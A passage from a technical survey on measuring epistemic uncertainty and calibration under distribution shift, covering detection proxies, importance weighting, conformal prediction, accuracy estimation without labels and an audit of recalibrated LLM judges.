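Most datasets have one label per input, so researchers usually judge epistemic uncertainty by a substitute task. A common one is *out-of-distribution detection*, in which the tester mixes source inputs with outside inputs and checks whether the model's uncertainty is higher on the outside inputs. The usual score is an AUROC, here the probability that a random outside input has higher uncertainty than a random source input.

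The best possible score for this task is the *input density ratio*, p_outside(x)/p_source(x). The Neyman-Pearson lemma implies that flagging the inputs with the highest ratio catches the most outside inputs for any given rate of false alarms. The ratio depends only on how common each input is in the two populations, not on the labels or the model's predictions, so it contains no information about the model's errors.

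A model can perfectly distinguish unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones and still misjudge its error on the unfamiliar ones. For example, a reward model trained on English conversations might judge Norwegian conversations equally well but only guess about proofs, even though both are unfamiliar.

| Pairs | Stated variance | Actual regret |
|---|---|---|
| English conversations | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Norwegian conversations | 0.10 | 0.01 |
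| Proofs | 0.05 | 0.25 |

The AUROC is 1, because every outside pair has a higher stated variance than every English pair. But an agent that relies on these variances will avoid good Norwegian answers and underestimate its regret on proofs by a factor of five. Correcting the stated regret would lower the AUROC to 0.75, given equal numbers of Norwegian pairs and proofs, because the model could no longer separate Norwegian from English.

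The substitution is common in research on epistemic uncertainty. *Deep Out-of-Distribution Uncertainty Quantification via Weight Entropy Maximization* (de Mathelin, Deheeger and colleagues, 2023) proposes training networks whose weights vary as much as the training data allow. The paper reports that this method ranked in the top three in every configuration of a detection benchmark with more than thirty competitors. In its small regression example, four methods have almost the same uncertainty on the training region but differ greatly outside it, so held-out data from the training distribution cannot show which one is right.

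Detection scores also cannot show whether a method has the right amount of uncertainty. Two of the four methods are versions of the paper's own, one with no assumption about how fast the true function can change and one with a limit on it. Both separate the training region clearly from its surroundings, but uncertainty rises much faster in the version without the limit. The right amount of uncertainty depends on the true function, which the detection score does not use.

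A detector can also succeed by recognizing irrelevant properties of the images. Paplhám and colleagues tested models that estimate people's ages from photographs, using drawings, dolls and animals as unfamiliar inputs. A simple classifier using the age models' features separated these inputs from the original photographs with an AUROC of 0.98. It also reached 0.94 on ordinary photographs of single faces from the same outside source, even though age can be estimated from those photographs. Much of the separation therefore came from where the images were collected.

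### Active learning and selective prediction

In *active learning*, a model's uncertainty determines which inputs people label next, and the tester measures how much the retrained model improves. For a single new label, the best score for choosing the input is the *expected error reduction*, which is how much the label should lower the retrained model's average error over the population. Regret instead concerns the current model at one input. If a reward model guesses about proofs but only one pair in a million contains proofs, its regret on those pairs is high, but labeling one of them will barely change its average error.

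Paplhám and colleagues tested this directly by using the true regret to choose which images to label. On seven image datasets, this was usually no better than choosing at random, and ordinary uncertainty scores from the same network beat it in 79 of 81 comparisons. On the age dataset, true regret did beat random choice. They also compared 31 ways of choosing what to label for the same type of network, and found that success at active learning mostly reflects good predictions. Under the log score, it correlated at 0.76 with low average regret in the retrained models, but at only 0.17 with how well their uncertainty ranked inputs by regret.

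Selective prediction is closer to the regret task, but the two tasks can rank inputs differently. The best score for selective prediction is the *total risk*, the model's expected loss at an input, which includes both regret and the randomness of the outcome. If the model gives the correct proof a 55% chance, its expected Brier score on that pair is 0.20, all of it regret. On an evenly split pair of poems, the expected Brier score is 0.25 and the regret is zero. Selective prediction should therefore reject the poems first, while someone trying to avoid inputs the model has not learned should reject the proofs first.

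To show how much the tasks differ, Paplhám and colleagues built a one-dimensional problem in which they knew the true function, the noise and the density of training inputs. They marked the 20% of inputs that each ideal score would select. The score for detection selected the region with few training points, the score for selective prediction selected the noisy region, and the score for regret selected the places where the fitted curve was wrong. The intersection of the inputs selected by total risk and by regret was 26% of the size of their union.

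### Ranking methods by regret

Paplhám and colleagues then compared fourteen methods on real images, including ensembles, dropout and the Laplace method. They used datasets in which several people had labeled each image, and treated the share of people who chose each label as its true probability. CIFAR-10H has about fifty labels for each of 10,000 small photographs. DCIC collects eight datasets on subjects such as plankton and tree species. APPA-REAL contains guesses of people's ages.

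The table shows how closely the ranking of methods by regret agreed with other rankings. A correlation of 1 means two rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. The "second run" column compares regret rankings from two separate training runs. For unfamiliar inputs, "near" sets resemble the training images more than "far" sets do. The DCIC figures are medians that exclude three datasets with unstable regret rankings.

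| Dataset | Second run | Detection, near | Detection, far | Active learning | Selective prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H | 0.93 | 0.18 | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.96 |
| DCIC | 0.71 | – | 0.21 | −0.06 | 0.81 |
| APPA-REAL | 0.92 | 0.64 | 0.47 | −0.08 | 0.92 |

On CIFAR-10H, the ensemble of separately trained networks ranked first at detecting near inputs but eighth by regret. SWAG, which samples networks from the final stretch of training, ranked eleventh at detection and second by regret. With fourteen methods, a correlation below 0.53 is not statistically distinguishable from zero, so only the 0.64 on APPA-REAL is clear evidence that detection and regret agree. That correlation fell to 0.17 when the age models learned from one label per image instead of the full set of guesses. The small positive correlations on CIFAR-10H are partly due to one method that came last on both tasks,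 and without it they would be −0.03 and −0.20.

The high agreement with selective prediction is weaker evidence than it looks. On CIFAR-10H, regret made up 69% of the total risk for the median method, and regret and total risk ranked the images almost identically, with a correlation of 0.99. A score for total risk therefore did well on both tasks. For thirteen of the fourteen methods, the aleatoric estimate even ranked images by regret better than the epistemic estimate did, though sometimes only slightly. On one of the tree datasets, where regret was only 23% of the risk, the rankings of methods on the two tasks had a correlation of only 0.25.

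These results also bear on the complaint that estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty are too strongly correlated to be separate quantities. On CIFAR-10H, the true quantities had a correlation of 0.87, so a high correlation between the estimates need not be a mistake. But current methods seem to separate the two uncertainties poorly where the distinction would matter. On the two datasets where total risk and regret clearly differed, using both of a method's estimates instead of one brought it only 4% and 9% closer to the best possible trade-off between total risk and regret.

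The rankings do not show which model has the least regret. The method that ranked first by normalized regret on CIFAR-10H had the highest regret before normalization, 0.81 compared with 0.14 for the ensemble. Regret rankings also depend on the choice of loss, and rankings under different losses had correlations of only 0.25 to 0.44. For example, if the true probability of a cat is 0.9 and the model predicts 0.55, the model has regret under the log and Brier scores but none under the error rate, because "cat" is still the best guess.

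Paplhám and colleagues acknowledge that annotator frequencies only approximate the true distribution. Sampling error in these frequencies inflates the measured regret. If people are evenly split between two classes, estimating the frequencies from fifty annotations adds about 0.01 to the regret under the log score, while using five adds about 0.12. Paplhám and colleagues also used only one network architecture per dataset and three to five training runs.

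The experiment's most important limit for uncertainty far from the training data is that it measured regret only on test images like the training images. It shows that a method's success at detection is a weak predictor of how well it identifies its regret on familiar inputs, but not whether detection is a better predictor on unfamiliar ones. Many detection benchmarks could not answer that question because their unfamiliar inputs have no correct answer. For example, a doll has no age, and a photograph of a rose belongs to none of CIFAR-10's ten classes. However, people can still judge the quality of an unusually long response to a prompt.

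### Two labels per input

Two labels per input are enough to measure average regret. Suppose two people independently compare the same pair of responses, and let y₁ and y₂ be 1 if they prefer the first response and 0 otherwise. For each pair, the tester computes

(p − y₁)(p − y₂).

Each difference averages p − q, and the labels are independent given the pair, so their product averages (p − q)², which is the Brier regret. With the 50% forecasts from the start of this section, the product is 0.25 when the two people agree and −0.25 when they disagree. People always agree on the proofs, so the average is 0.25. They agree on half the poems, so the average is zero, with a standard error of 0.011 for 500 pairs.

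The same calculation tests whether stated variances are the right size. The tester groups pairs by stated variance and compares that variance with the average product in each group. If 500 pairs have a stated variance of 0.04 but their products average 0.12, the model understates its average regret on them by a factor of three. A regret-coverage curve would not reveal this error because it uses only the order of the estimates. The test works on any inputs that people can judge, but the labels must come from different people, because two labels from the same person would measure regret against that person's tastes.

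Some evaluations use only one label per input. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Epistemic Predictions* (Manchingal, Mubashar and colleagues, 2025) covers models that output a set of possible distributions, where a larger set expresses more ignorance. Its score is the distance from the label to the nearest distribution in the set, plus λ times a penalty for the set's size, where λ is a weight the user chooses.

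This score cannot distinguish the poems from the proofs. A precise forecast of 50% has a distance of 0.69 (the log score) and no penalty. A set containing every probability from 0 to 1 has a distance of 0 and a penalty of 0.69λ. If λ is less than 1, the set gets the better score on both kinds of pair, even though the precise forecast is right for the poems. The score helps users choose between precision and caution, but it doesn't show whether the caution is justified.

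### Retraining on synthetic data

If researchers design the process that generates the data, they know the true function and can compute regret at any input. They can also draw new training sets and see how much the predictions change. Jiménez and colleagues drew 20 datasets from such a process and trained ten networks on each, using different random initializations. The process combined a fast-changing function with little noise on one side and a simple function with more noise on the other.

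This design separates two sources of variation. Networks trained on the same dataset differ because of their random initializations, and the average prediction also changes from one dataset to the next. An ordinary ensemble trains all its networks on one dataset, so its spread leaves out the second source. With 100 training points, the average variance across all the retrained networks was 0.041, but the ensemble's estimate was 0.007.

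Even the full variance leaves out systematic error. Under squared loss, the average regret over repeated training is

(average prediction − true value)² + variance of the predictions.

If all the networks smooth over the same rapid changes in the function, they will agree but all be wrong. Jiménez and colleagues observed this on the side where the function changes quickly.

Jiménez and colleagues recommend treating epistemic estimates as lower bounds on the uncertainty that could be removed. This is a sensible warning about ensembles, but it does not hold for every method they tested. With 100 training points, three of the eight methods gave variances above the reference, including 4.2 for the Laplace method. They attribute high estimates from some Bayesian methods to those methods failing to learn the function from so little data. An agent that relied on those estimates would probably be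 too cautious.

For real data, the researchers split a large training set into 100 separate parts and trained five networks on each. This gives the variance of a model trained on 1% of the data, which is usually larger than that of a model trained on all of it. The true function is also unknown, so the systematic error cannot be measured. Synthetic processes avoid both problems and allow tests at any distance from the training data, but the results may depend on the function the researchers chose.

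### Judging uncertainty by the decision it serves

Bickford Smith and colleagues argue in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* that the right measure of uncertainty depends on the decision. They define uncertainty as the loss a decision-maker expects from the best action, given its beliefs. This expected loss is the variance when the task is to predict a single number under squared loss, and the entropy when the task is to state probabilities that are judged by the log score.

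In the earlier example, an error has a loss of 1 and an abstention has a loss of 0.2. At confidence 0.9 the agent should act, so its uncertainty is 0.1. At confidence 0.6 or 0.5 it should abstain, so its uncertainty is 0.2. Entropy differs between 0.6 and 0.5, but that difference doesn't affect what this agent should do. The agent also doesn't need to know whether a 50% forecast comes from ignorance or from real disagreement. It needs only the total risk, which a tester can check with one label per input.

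Paplhám and colleagues agree that researchers should state which decision an uncertainty estimate is meant to support. The estimate can still be inaccurate, because the expected loss is calculated from the model's own beliefs. Bickford Smith and colleagues themselves stress that the best action under those beliefs may be a poor one in reality, so the estimate needs an outside test.

If an agent ranks responses by predicted rating minus twice the stated standard deviation, and its goal is a high average rating, that standard deviation should reflect regret. Suppose the model correctly predicts a mean rating of 8 for a response, but individual ratings have a standard deviation of 2. The regret is zero, but the average squared error on single ratings is 4. If developers set the stated standard deviation to match those errors, the response scores 8 − 2 × 2 = 4. The agent would then prefer a response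 with a mean rating of 6 and a standard deviation of 0.5, which scores 5, and would reject the better response only because people disagree about it.

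## What labels from the training distribution can show about other regions

All the measures described so far need labels from the target population. Often a tester has only source labels and unlabeled target inputs, such as responses that an optimizer has produced but nobody has rated. If the inputs have changed but people's judgments of them have not, and the source contains every kind of target input, the tester can estimate calibration on the target by reweighting the source labels. Where the source has no data, any estimate depends on assumptions about unobserved outcomes.

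### Reweighting source labels

Let f(x, y) be any quantity that the tester wants to average over the target, such as the Brier score of the model's forecast at input x when the outcome is y. Under covariate shift, p(y | x) is the same in both populations. If the source density is also positive wherever the target density is, then

E_target[f(X, Y)] = Σ p_target(x) p(y | x) f(x, y)

= Σ p_source(x) p(y | x) × [p_target(x) / p_source(x)] × f(x, y)

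= E_source[w(X) f(X, Y)],

where w(x) = p_target(x) / p_source(x) is the *density ratio*. The second line multiplies and divides by the source density, so the derivation fails wherever that density is zero. Statisticians call this method *importance weighting*. *Unsupervised Calibration under Covariate Shift* (2020) applies it to the loss used to recalibrate a classifier.

In the software company example, code made up half the source pairs at 0.8 and nine tenths of the target pairs. Each code pair therefore gets a weight of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, and each everyday pair gets 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. Suppose the tester has 100 source pairs at 0.8, and people preferred the first response in 45 of 50 everyday pairs and 35 of 50 code pairs. The weighted frequency is (0.2 × 45 + 1.8 × 35) / 100 = 72%, which is the true target frequency. The Brier score is 0.10 on the everyday pairs and 0.22 on the code pairs, so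 weighting raises the average from 0.16 to 0.208.

Calibration error needs one more step, because accuracy is a property of a group and not of a single prediction. The tester computes a weighted accuracy and a weighted mean confidence in each bin, and weights the bins by their share of the total weight:

weighted ECE = Σ_b (W_b / W) × |acc_w(b) − conf_w(b)|.

Here W_b is the total weight in bin b and W is the total weight of all labels. In the example, the gap is zero without weights and eight points with them.

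*Calibrated Prediction with Covariate Shift via Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2020) instead minimizes a weighted upper bound on the target's calibration error, which it links to the Brier score. The Brier score is never smaller than the squared calibration error, so a low weighted Brier score guarantees a low calibration error. But the calibration error can also be low when the score is high, as in the example, where the weighted Brier score is 0.208 and the squared calibration error is only 0.0064.

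The tester usually has to estimate the density ratio. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) describes how to do this with a classifier trained to tell source inputs from target inputs, which requires no outcome labels. If the classifier gives a probability p̂ that an input came from the target, the input's weight is p̂/(1 − p̂), up to a constant that cancels. A probability of 90% gives a weight of 9, 99% gives 99, and 99.9% gives 999, so small errors in the classifier matter most for the source inputs that look most like the target. In the paper's experiments, a random forest sometimes gave a probability of exactly 1, and so an infinite weight, until the researchers limited its probabilities to between 0.01 and 0.99. Such limits stabilize the estimate but give too little weight to the inputs that matter most. Sometimes the ratio follows from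 how the target data were produced. For example, if a developer keeps the highest-scoring of n random responses to a prompt, no weight exceeds n.

### How many labels the weights leave

If labels are independent and each has variance σ², their weighted average has variance σ² Σw_i² / (Σw_i)². An unweighted average of n labels has variance σ²/n. The two are equal when n is the *effective sample size*:

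ESS = (Σ w_i)² / Σ w_i².

Suppose a tester has 1,000 source labels. Ten are for inputs that resemble the target, and each of these labels has weight 100. The other 990 have weight 0.1 each. The weights sum to 1,099 and their squares to about 100,010, so the effective sample size (ESS) is 1,099² / 100,010, or about 12. If the accuracy is 70%, the standard error is √(0.21/12), or about 13 percentage points, compared with 1.4 points for 1,000 equally weighted labels. The tester could easily miss an overconfidence of 15 points. With the same mix of weights, an ESS of 500 would take about 41,000 source labels.

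In large samples, the effective sample size is about the number of labels divided by the average squared density ratio. In *Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift*, Pournaderi (2026) proves that the error of weighted estimates of interval coverage shrinks at the usual rate of one over the square root of the number of labels only if this average is finite, regardless of the largest possible weight.

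The average squared ratio can be infinite even if the source contains every kind of target input. Suppose the logarithm of response length is normally distributed with the same mean in both populations, but with twice the standard deviation in the target. Very long responses are then so much more common in the target that the average is infinite. Under Pournaderi's further conditions, halving the error in this example takes roughly sixteen times as many labels, instead of the usual four.

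The ESS can be high even when the source sample overlaps poorly with the target. In the example with 1,000 labels, the ten heavy labels represent 91% of the target. A tester who draws only 100 source labels has a 37% chance of drawing no heavy ones. Every weight is then 0.1 and the ESS is 100, the maximum, although the labels contain no information about most of the target. A simple check is to compare the weighted source inputs with the target inputs. If the weighted source inputs average 300 words and the target inputs average 800, the weights have not corrected the shift.

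Estimating the weights also changes the uncertainty of the result, and can even reduce it. For the weight models that Pournaderi studies, bootstrap intervals are correct if the tester re-estimates the weights in every resample, but not if the tester keeps the original weights.

### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* turns any model's predictions into intervals with guaranteed interval coverage. The simplest version, split conformal prediction, builds a 95% interval for the rating of a new response in four steps:

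1. Train a model on one part of the labeled data, so that it predicts a rating μ(x) for any response x.
2. Compute the errors |y − μ(x)| on n other labeled responses.
3. Add one infinite value, which stands for the unknown error on the new response.
4. Find the smallest of these n + 1 values that is at least as large as 95% of them, and extend the interval by that amount on both sides of the prediction.

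With 99 labels, the fourth step selects the 95th smallest error. If that error is 1.8 points and the model predicts 7, the interval runs from 5.2 to 8.8. If the new response comes from the same population as the 99, its error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 among the 100 errors, so it has a 95% chance of being one of the 95 smallest. This holds even for a bad model, but a bad model has large errors and therefore wide intervals.

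The infinite value corrects for small samples. Pournaderi gives the example of a 90% interval based on ten labels. Without the infinite value, the method would select the ninth smallest error, and the probability that a new error is no larger is only 9/11, or about 82%.

*Weighted* conformal prediction, which Tibshirani and colleagues introduced, extends the guarantee to covariate shift. Instead of counting all n + 1 values equally, it gives each labeled response's error a share of the total weight in proportion to its density ratio. The infinite value gets the share of the new response:

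w(x) / (Σ w_i + w(x)).

The method then selects the smallest value such that all values up to it hold at least 95% of the total weight.

In the example with 1,000 labels, suppose the new response also has weight 100. The total weight is 1,199, so the infinite value holds 100/1,199 = 8.3% of it. The finite errors hold the other 91.7%. That is short of 95%, so the 95% interval is infinite and the method in effect abstains. The tester would need 19 heavy labels, not ten, to get a finite 95% interval. A 90% interval would be finite with ten, but it would have to be wide enough to cover the largest of the ten heavy errors.

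If the density ratio is correct, the 95% coverage holds on average over the target distribution and over possible sets of source labels, but it can still fail for particular kinds of response. Tibshirani and colleagues found that weighting raised interval coverage from 82% to 91% on shifted engineering data, where the goal was 90%.

### Two worlds with the same data

Importance weighting cannot help if the source contains nothing like the target. Suppose no source response is longer than 500 words, every target response has about 800 words, and the reward model gives a probability of 0.8 that people prefer the first response in each target pair. People prefer the first response in 80% of these pairs in world A and 20% in world B, but their preferences about shorter responses are the same in both worlds. The source labels are therefore the same, as are the unlabeled target inputs, so everything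 a tester can compute from them is also the same, including the trained model, the spread of an ensemble and the calibration error on the source.

Any test that uses only these data to certify that a model is calibrated on the target will certify it with the same probability in both worlds, because the data are the same in both. If the tester allows at most a 5% chance of certifying the model in world B, where it is wrong by 60 points, the test also has at most a 5% chance of certifying it in world A, where it is calibrated. The tester could do equally well by ignoring the data and certifying 5% of models at random. More source labels or unlabeled inputs don't help, because they only give more precise information about what the two worlds have in common.

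The same argument applies where source and target overlap, if people's preferences may have changed between them. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove a general version in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. Source data, target inputs and the tester's assumptions together determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the target only if they also determine p(y | x) there. Estimating a model's accuracy is then as hard as finding the best possible predictor.

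A model can still give valid intervals in both worlds by making them wide enough. An interval from 0 to 10 contains every rating, however people feel about long responses. Han, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, study classifiers that output a set of possible classes, which should contain the true class at a required rate for every class. They construct two target populations that can't be told apart without target labels but need different sets. Without those labels, any rule that works for both must output unnecessarily large sets on one of them. A classifier can therefore produce valid sets without target labels, but it needs them to produce useful ones. With ten classes, a required rate of 90%, and a confidence level of 95%, their method needs at least 57 target labels per class before it can exclude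 any class from a set.

### Assumptions that rule out one of the worlds

A tester can avoid this result by making an assumption that rules out world A or world B, such as *smoothness*, which limits how quickly the preference frequency changes with length. Suppose people prefer the first response in 80% of the pairs that receive 0.8 at 500 words, and this frequency changes by at most five percentage points per hundred words. At 800 words it is then between 65% and 95%, so the model is overconfident by at most 15 points. If the limit is 20 points per hundred words, the frequency can be anywhere from 20% to 100%, which again allows world B. The source labels can show that a proposed limit is too low, but not that it holds beyond 500 words.

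A *known functional form* gives more precise answers. If the average rating rises in a straight line with length, the source labels determine the line and therefore the rating at 800 words. But the source data would look the same if ratings rose up to 600 words and then fell because readers lost patience. Assuming a straight line is reasonable if a well-tested physical law implies it, but no such law exists for human preferences.

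*Invariance* is the assumption that some relation is the same in both populations. Covariate shift is one example. Another is *label shift*, where class frequencies change but the distribution of inputs within each class, p(x | y), does not. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) weights examples by a likelihood ratio in both cases. Under label shift, this is the ratio of class frequencies. *Estimating calibration error under label shift without labels* (2023) estimates these ratios from labeled source data and the model's predictions on unlabeled target inputs. Every class in the target must also occur in the source.

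Assuming covariate shift rather than label shift can change whether a model appears calibrated. Suppose half of all source responses are factually correct, and that 80% of correct responses and 20% of incorrect ones contain a link. A model gives responses with a link an 80% chance of being correct and the rest a 20% chance, so it is calibrated on the source. In the target, 68% of responses contain a link. Under covariate shift, the model is still calibrated. Under label shift, the share of correct responses must have risen to 80%. Responses with a link are then correct 94% of the time and the rest 50% of the time, so the calibration error is 19 points. Garg and colleagues use a similar example to show that no single method can be right under both assumptions when the tester doesn't know which one holds.

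Invariance can also make weighting easier. Tibshirani and colleagues point out that if a shift comes entirely from a change in one simple variable, the weights depend only on that variable. If only the mix of topics has changed, a tester can weight responses by topic alone. But if an optimizer has also made the responses on each topic longer, these weights don't correct for the added length.

In each case, the claim about the target is only as strong as the assumption, so a tester should report both together. For example, a tester could write that a model is "overconfident by at most 15 points at 800 words, if the preference frequency changes by at most five points per hundred words".

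### Predicting accuracy without target labels

Several methods predict a model's accuracy on a target from its outputs alone. The simplest uses the model's average confidence. This assumes that confidence matches accuracy on the target, so it can't test that assumption. Another method trains two networks with different random seeds and uses their disagreement rate as an estimate of the error rate. It fails if both networks make the same mistakes.

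Garg and colleagues proposed *average thresholded confidence* (ATC). Suppose a reward model is right on 85% of source pairs. The tester finds the confidence threshold that 85% of source pairs exceed, say 0.7. If 72% of target pairs exceed it, the estimated target accuracy is 72%. This assumes that the same threshold matches accuracy on both the source and the target.

They tested these methods on image and text classifiers. The table shows the average difference between estimated and true accuracy, in percentage points, for some of the image tests. "Weighting" applies importance weights based on the classifier's confidence. The classes in Living-17 and Nonliving-26 are broad groups of animals or objects. The "same" tests contain the kinds of animal or object used in training, and the "new" tests contain other kinds from the same classes.

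| Test | Average confidence | Weighting | Disagreement | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, natural shifts | 6.0 | 6.5 | 6.2 | 0.8 |
| Living-17, same | 10.5 | 11.1 | 9.9 | 4.2 |
| Living-17, new | 26.1 | 27.0 | 23.5 | 11.4 |
| Nonliving-26, same | 16.1 | 17.2 | 16.6 | 10.3 |
| Nonliving-26, new | 29.9 | 31.5 | 29.6 | 18.3 |

ATC was the most accurate in every row, but all the methods were much worse on new kinds of animal or object, which is where a tester most needs the estimate. These errors carry over to calibration estimates. If a tester subtracts ATC's accuracy estimate from the mean confidence and finds that the model is overconfident by ten points, an average error of 11.4 points could account for all of it. *When does distribution shift break graph neural networks calibration?* (2026) corrects confidence without target labels and acknowledges that the correction is only as reliable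 as the accuracy estimate it uses.

Rare classes cause another problem. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) notes that classifiers tend to be overconfident on common classes and underconfident on rare ones. Suppose predictions of a common class have confidence 0.90 and accuracy 88%, and those of a rare class have confidence 0.60 and accuracy 78%. If nine tenths of predictions are of the common class, average confidence and accuracy are both 87%. If the mix becomes even, average confidence falls to 75% but accuracy only to 83%. Li and colleagues recalibrate each class separately, which would fix this example, and report 43% less estimation error than earlier methods on real-world classification tasks. They focus mainly on changes in how images are acquired, such as a different scanner, but their correction for each class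 still comes from source labels.

Some methods adjust confidence according to how unfamiliar an input is. In *Query2Uncertainty* (2026), Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues do this for systems that detect objects around a vehicle. They estimate how common an object's internal features were in training and adjust the strength of the recalibration accordingly. They report better calibration than standard methods under shifts such as heavy rain and snow. But the correction has a fixed maximum, so beyond some distance it stops growing even if the errors keep growing. The method also assumes that unfamiliar objects are the ones the detector misjudges, an assumption that failed in the earlier example of Norwegian conversations and mathematical proofs.

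A more cautious approach is to estimate the model's worst plausible accuracy on the target inputs. The tester trains a second model, called a critic, to agree with the first on source data and disagree with it as much as possible on target inputs. The rate at which they still agree on the target inputs serves as a lower bound on the first model's accuracy there. *ODD* (2025) improves this bound by not rewarding the critic for disagreement where source and target overlap, since the source labels already constrain the answer there. The bound holds only if the true labels are at least as favourable to the first model as the critic's, and the tester cannot check this from target inputs alone.

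*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) observes that research on performance estimation has mostly relied on strong assumptions about the source of the shift, commonly that p(y | x) stays the same. In practice, the population and data quality can change together. No method of this kind can distinguish worlds A and B, because its inputs are the same in both.

### An audit of recalibrated LLM judges

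In their September 2026 study of language models as judges, Afrin and Shihab used eight domains to measure how well a recalibration learned in one domain works in another. Each judge received the question, a reference answer and the answer it rated. Most of the labels came from fixed rules, such as matching the final number or running unit tests. For summaries and one set of factual questions, the rules measured overlap with a reference text, and a small language model decided borderline cases.

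For every ordered pair of domains, they fitted each recalibration on 24 source questions and tested it on 24 target questions. They kept another 16 target questions as a labeled sample. With eight judges and 56 ordered pairs, the main experiment had 448 transfers. The table shows the average change in Brier score from the raw scores' average of 0.414, and the harm rate, the share of transfers where recalibration made the Brier score worse.

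| Recalibration | Labels from | Change in Brier score | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | One source domain | −0.147 | 13% |
| Temperature scaling | All domains except the target | −0.163 | 17% |
| Temperature scaling | 16 target questions | −0.171 | 9% |
| Platt scaling | One source domain | −0.052 | 34% |
| Platt scaling, importance-weighted | One source domain | −0.052 | 34% |
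| Platt scaling | 16 target questions | −0.136 | 12% |
| Label-shift correction | One source domain, plus unlabeled target scores | +0.023 | 49% |

Target labels helped Platt scaling much more than temperature scaling. Temperature scaling, which has only one parameter, already worked fairly well with source labels, probably because most judges were overconfident in every domain. This may not hold for better judges. Four larger models had better raw scores (0.299), and Platt scaling fitted on source labels made them slightly worse on average, with a harm rate of 55%. Fitting it on 16 target labels instead improved their Brier score by 0.118. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed the same pattern, but it was the only frontier model in the study.

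Afrin and Shihab found that importance weighting had no effect in their real transfers. Their implementation worked, since it lowered the Brier score from 0.324 to 0.256 in an artificial shift where weighting should help. But in the real transfers, the classifier that estimated the weights typically separated source from target questions perfectly. No source question resembled the target more than the others did, so the weights were almost equal after they limited the largest ones. The median effective sample size was 23.9 out of 24, even though the classifier found no overlap between source and target. The classifier used only the words in the questions, so another representation might show more overlap.

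The audit was mainly about the *accuracy gap*, the change in the share of correct answers from source to target. The gap was a weak predictor of failure. The correlation of 0.25 reported earlier was calculated using separate target labels for the gap and the outcome. Using the same labels for both would have given 0.44.

An accuracy gap between source and target proves miscalibration on the target if mean confidence matches accuracy on the source but falls by less than accuracy does. This is because calibration error is always at least as large as the difference between mean confidence and accuracy. For example, if a judge's mean confidence and accuracy are both 90% on the source, but on the target its confidence is 85% and its accuracy is 60%, its calibration error there is at least 85 − 60 = 25 points. A small accuracy gap doesn't establish whether the judge is calibrated on the target,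 as the earlier example with swapped rates showed.

Afrin and Shihab turned this bound into a formal test by subtracting margins for sampling error. With 16 labels from each domain, the margins total more than 260 percentage points, so the test can never detect a failure. With 1,024 labels from each, they still total 33 points, which explains the test's low power.

The comparison with the source is also unnecessary. Measuring the share of correct answers on the target already requires target labels, so the tester can compare the judge's mean confidence with that share directly. With the same conservative margins and 1,024 target labels, this direct test would detect any difference that exceeds the tester's tolerated error by more than about 11 points.

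## Testing on labelled data at increasing distances from training

A developer who has no labels from the region where a model will be used can still imitate the shift with labelled data from elsewhere. The developer trains the model on part of the range those data cover and tests it on parts that are further and further away. This measures how quickly calibration gets worse with distance, for one kind of model and one kind of shift.

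### Building a graded test

Suppose a developer has comparisons of responses up to 800 words long and expects an optimizer to produce longer ones. The developer can train a reward model only on pairs of up to 500 words, hold out a random sample of these pairs as a baseline, and then test the model on pairs of 500–600, 600–700 and 700–800 words. Length is the *shift variable*, the quantity that changes as inputs move away from the training data. The shift variable should be the quantity that will change in use. Testing on longer responses doesn't measure how well calibrated the model will be if the optimizer makes responses more flattering instead.

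The developer must make every choice about the model, including when to stop training and how to recalibrate, using only pairs of up to 500 words. If the developer tries ten recalibration methods and keeps the one with the lowest error at 700–800 words, that band has become part of the source, and the error measured there is too low.

It helps to include a step where source and target still overlap. Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026), in *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, do this by assigning examples to the source at random, with a probability that falls as the shift variable rises, from 82% at one standard deviation below the mean to 50% at the mean and 18% at one standard deviation above it. The remaining examples form the target, so its values are mostly high but few lie outside the source's range. If a model is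 calibrated on the source but fails at this step, reweighted source labels could in principle reveal the failure, although they can't do so beyond the source's range.

Related records must stay on the same side of every split. Lawal and colleagues showed this with NASA data on simulated jet engines, where each engine supplies many measurements over its life. They calibrated conformal intervals for remaining life either on engines held out from training or on randomly drawn measurements, which let the same engine supply both training and calibration data. With the random draw, the 95% intervals of split conformal prediction contained the true value for only 90% of measurements on new engines, compared with 96% when they kept engines whole. In the worst band of remaining life, coverage fell from 90% to 78%. The model's errors are smaller on engines it has seen, so the random draw made the intervals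 too narrow. Comparisons that share a prompt can cause the same problem in a test of a reward model.

The developer should report each band separately, as with the distance bands described earlier. Even then, the result is for a model trained on examples of at most 500 words. If the developer retrains on all the data and an optimizer reaches 1,100 words, the test is informative only if calibration changes between 800 and 1,100 words about as it did between 500 and 800.

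### Classifiers on corrupted images

Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues (2019) ran the best-known graded test of classifiers in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* They distorted the test images of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five intensities each. The correct labels stayed the same, so the researchers could measure accuracy and calibration at every intensity. Both got worse as the distortion increased. They also rotated and translated images of handwritten digits by increasing amounts.

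On the digits, the ranking of methods changed with the amount of distortion, so the undistorted results were a poor guide to choosing a method for distorted digits. A variational network had the lowest accuracy on undistorted digits but the best Brier score, by a wide margin, under strong distortion. Temperature scaling, fitted on undistorted digits, gave well-calibrated predictions on similar digits. Under distortion, nearly every other method except the unadjusted network had a better Brier score.

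*Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared three recent image models (ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA) with three older ones on ImageNet and on copies of it altered by 19 kinds of corruption, each at five severities. On clean images, the recent models were underconfident. ConvNeXt was right on 86.2% of images and had an ECE of 9.4%, while an older vision transformer was right on 81.8% and had an ECE of 3.8%. As corruption increased, the older models' ECE rose, but the recent models' ECE fell even though they made more errors.

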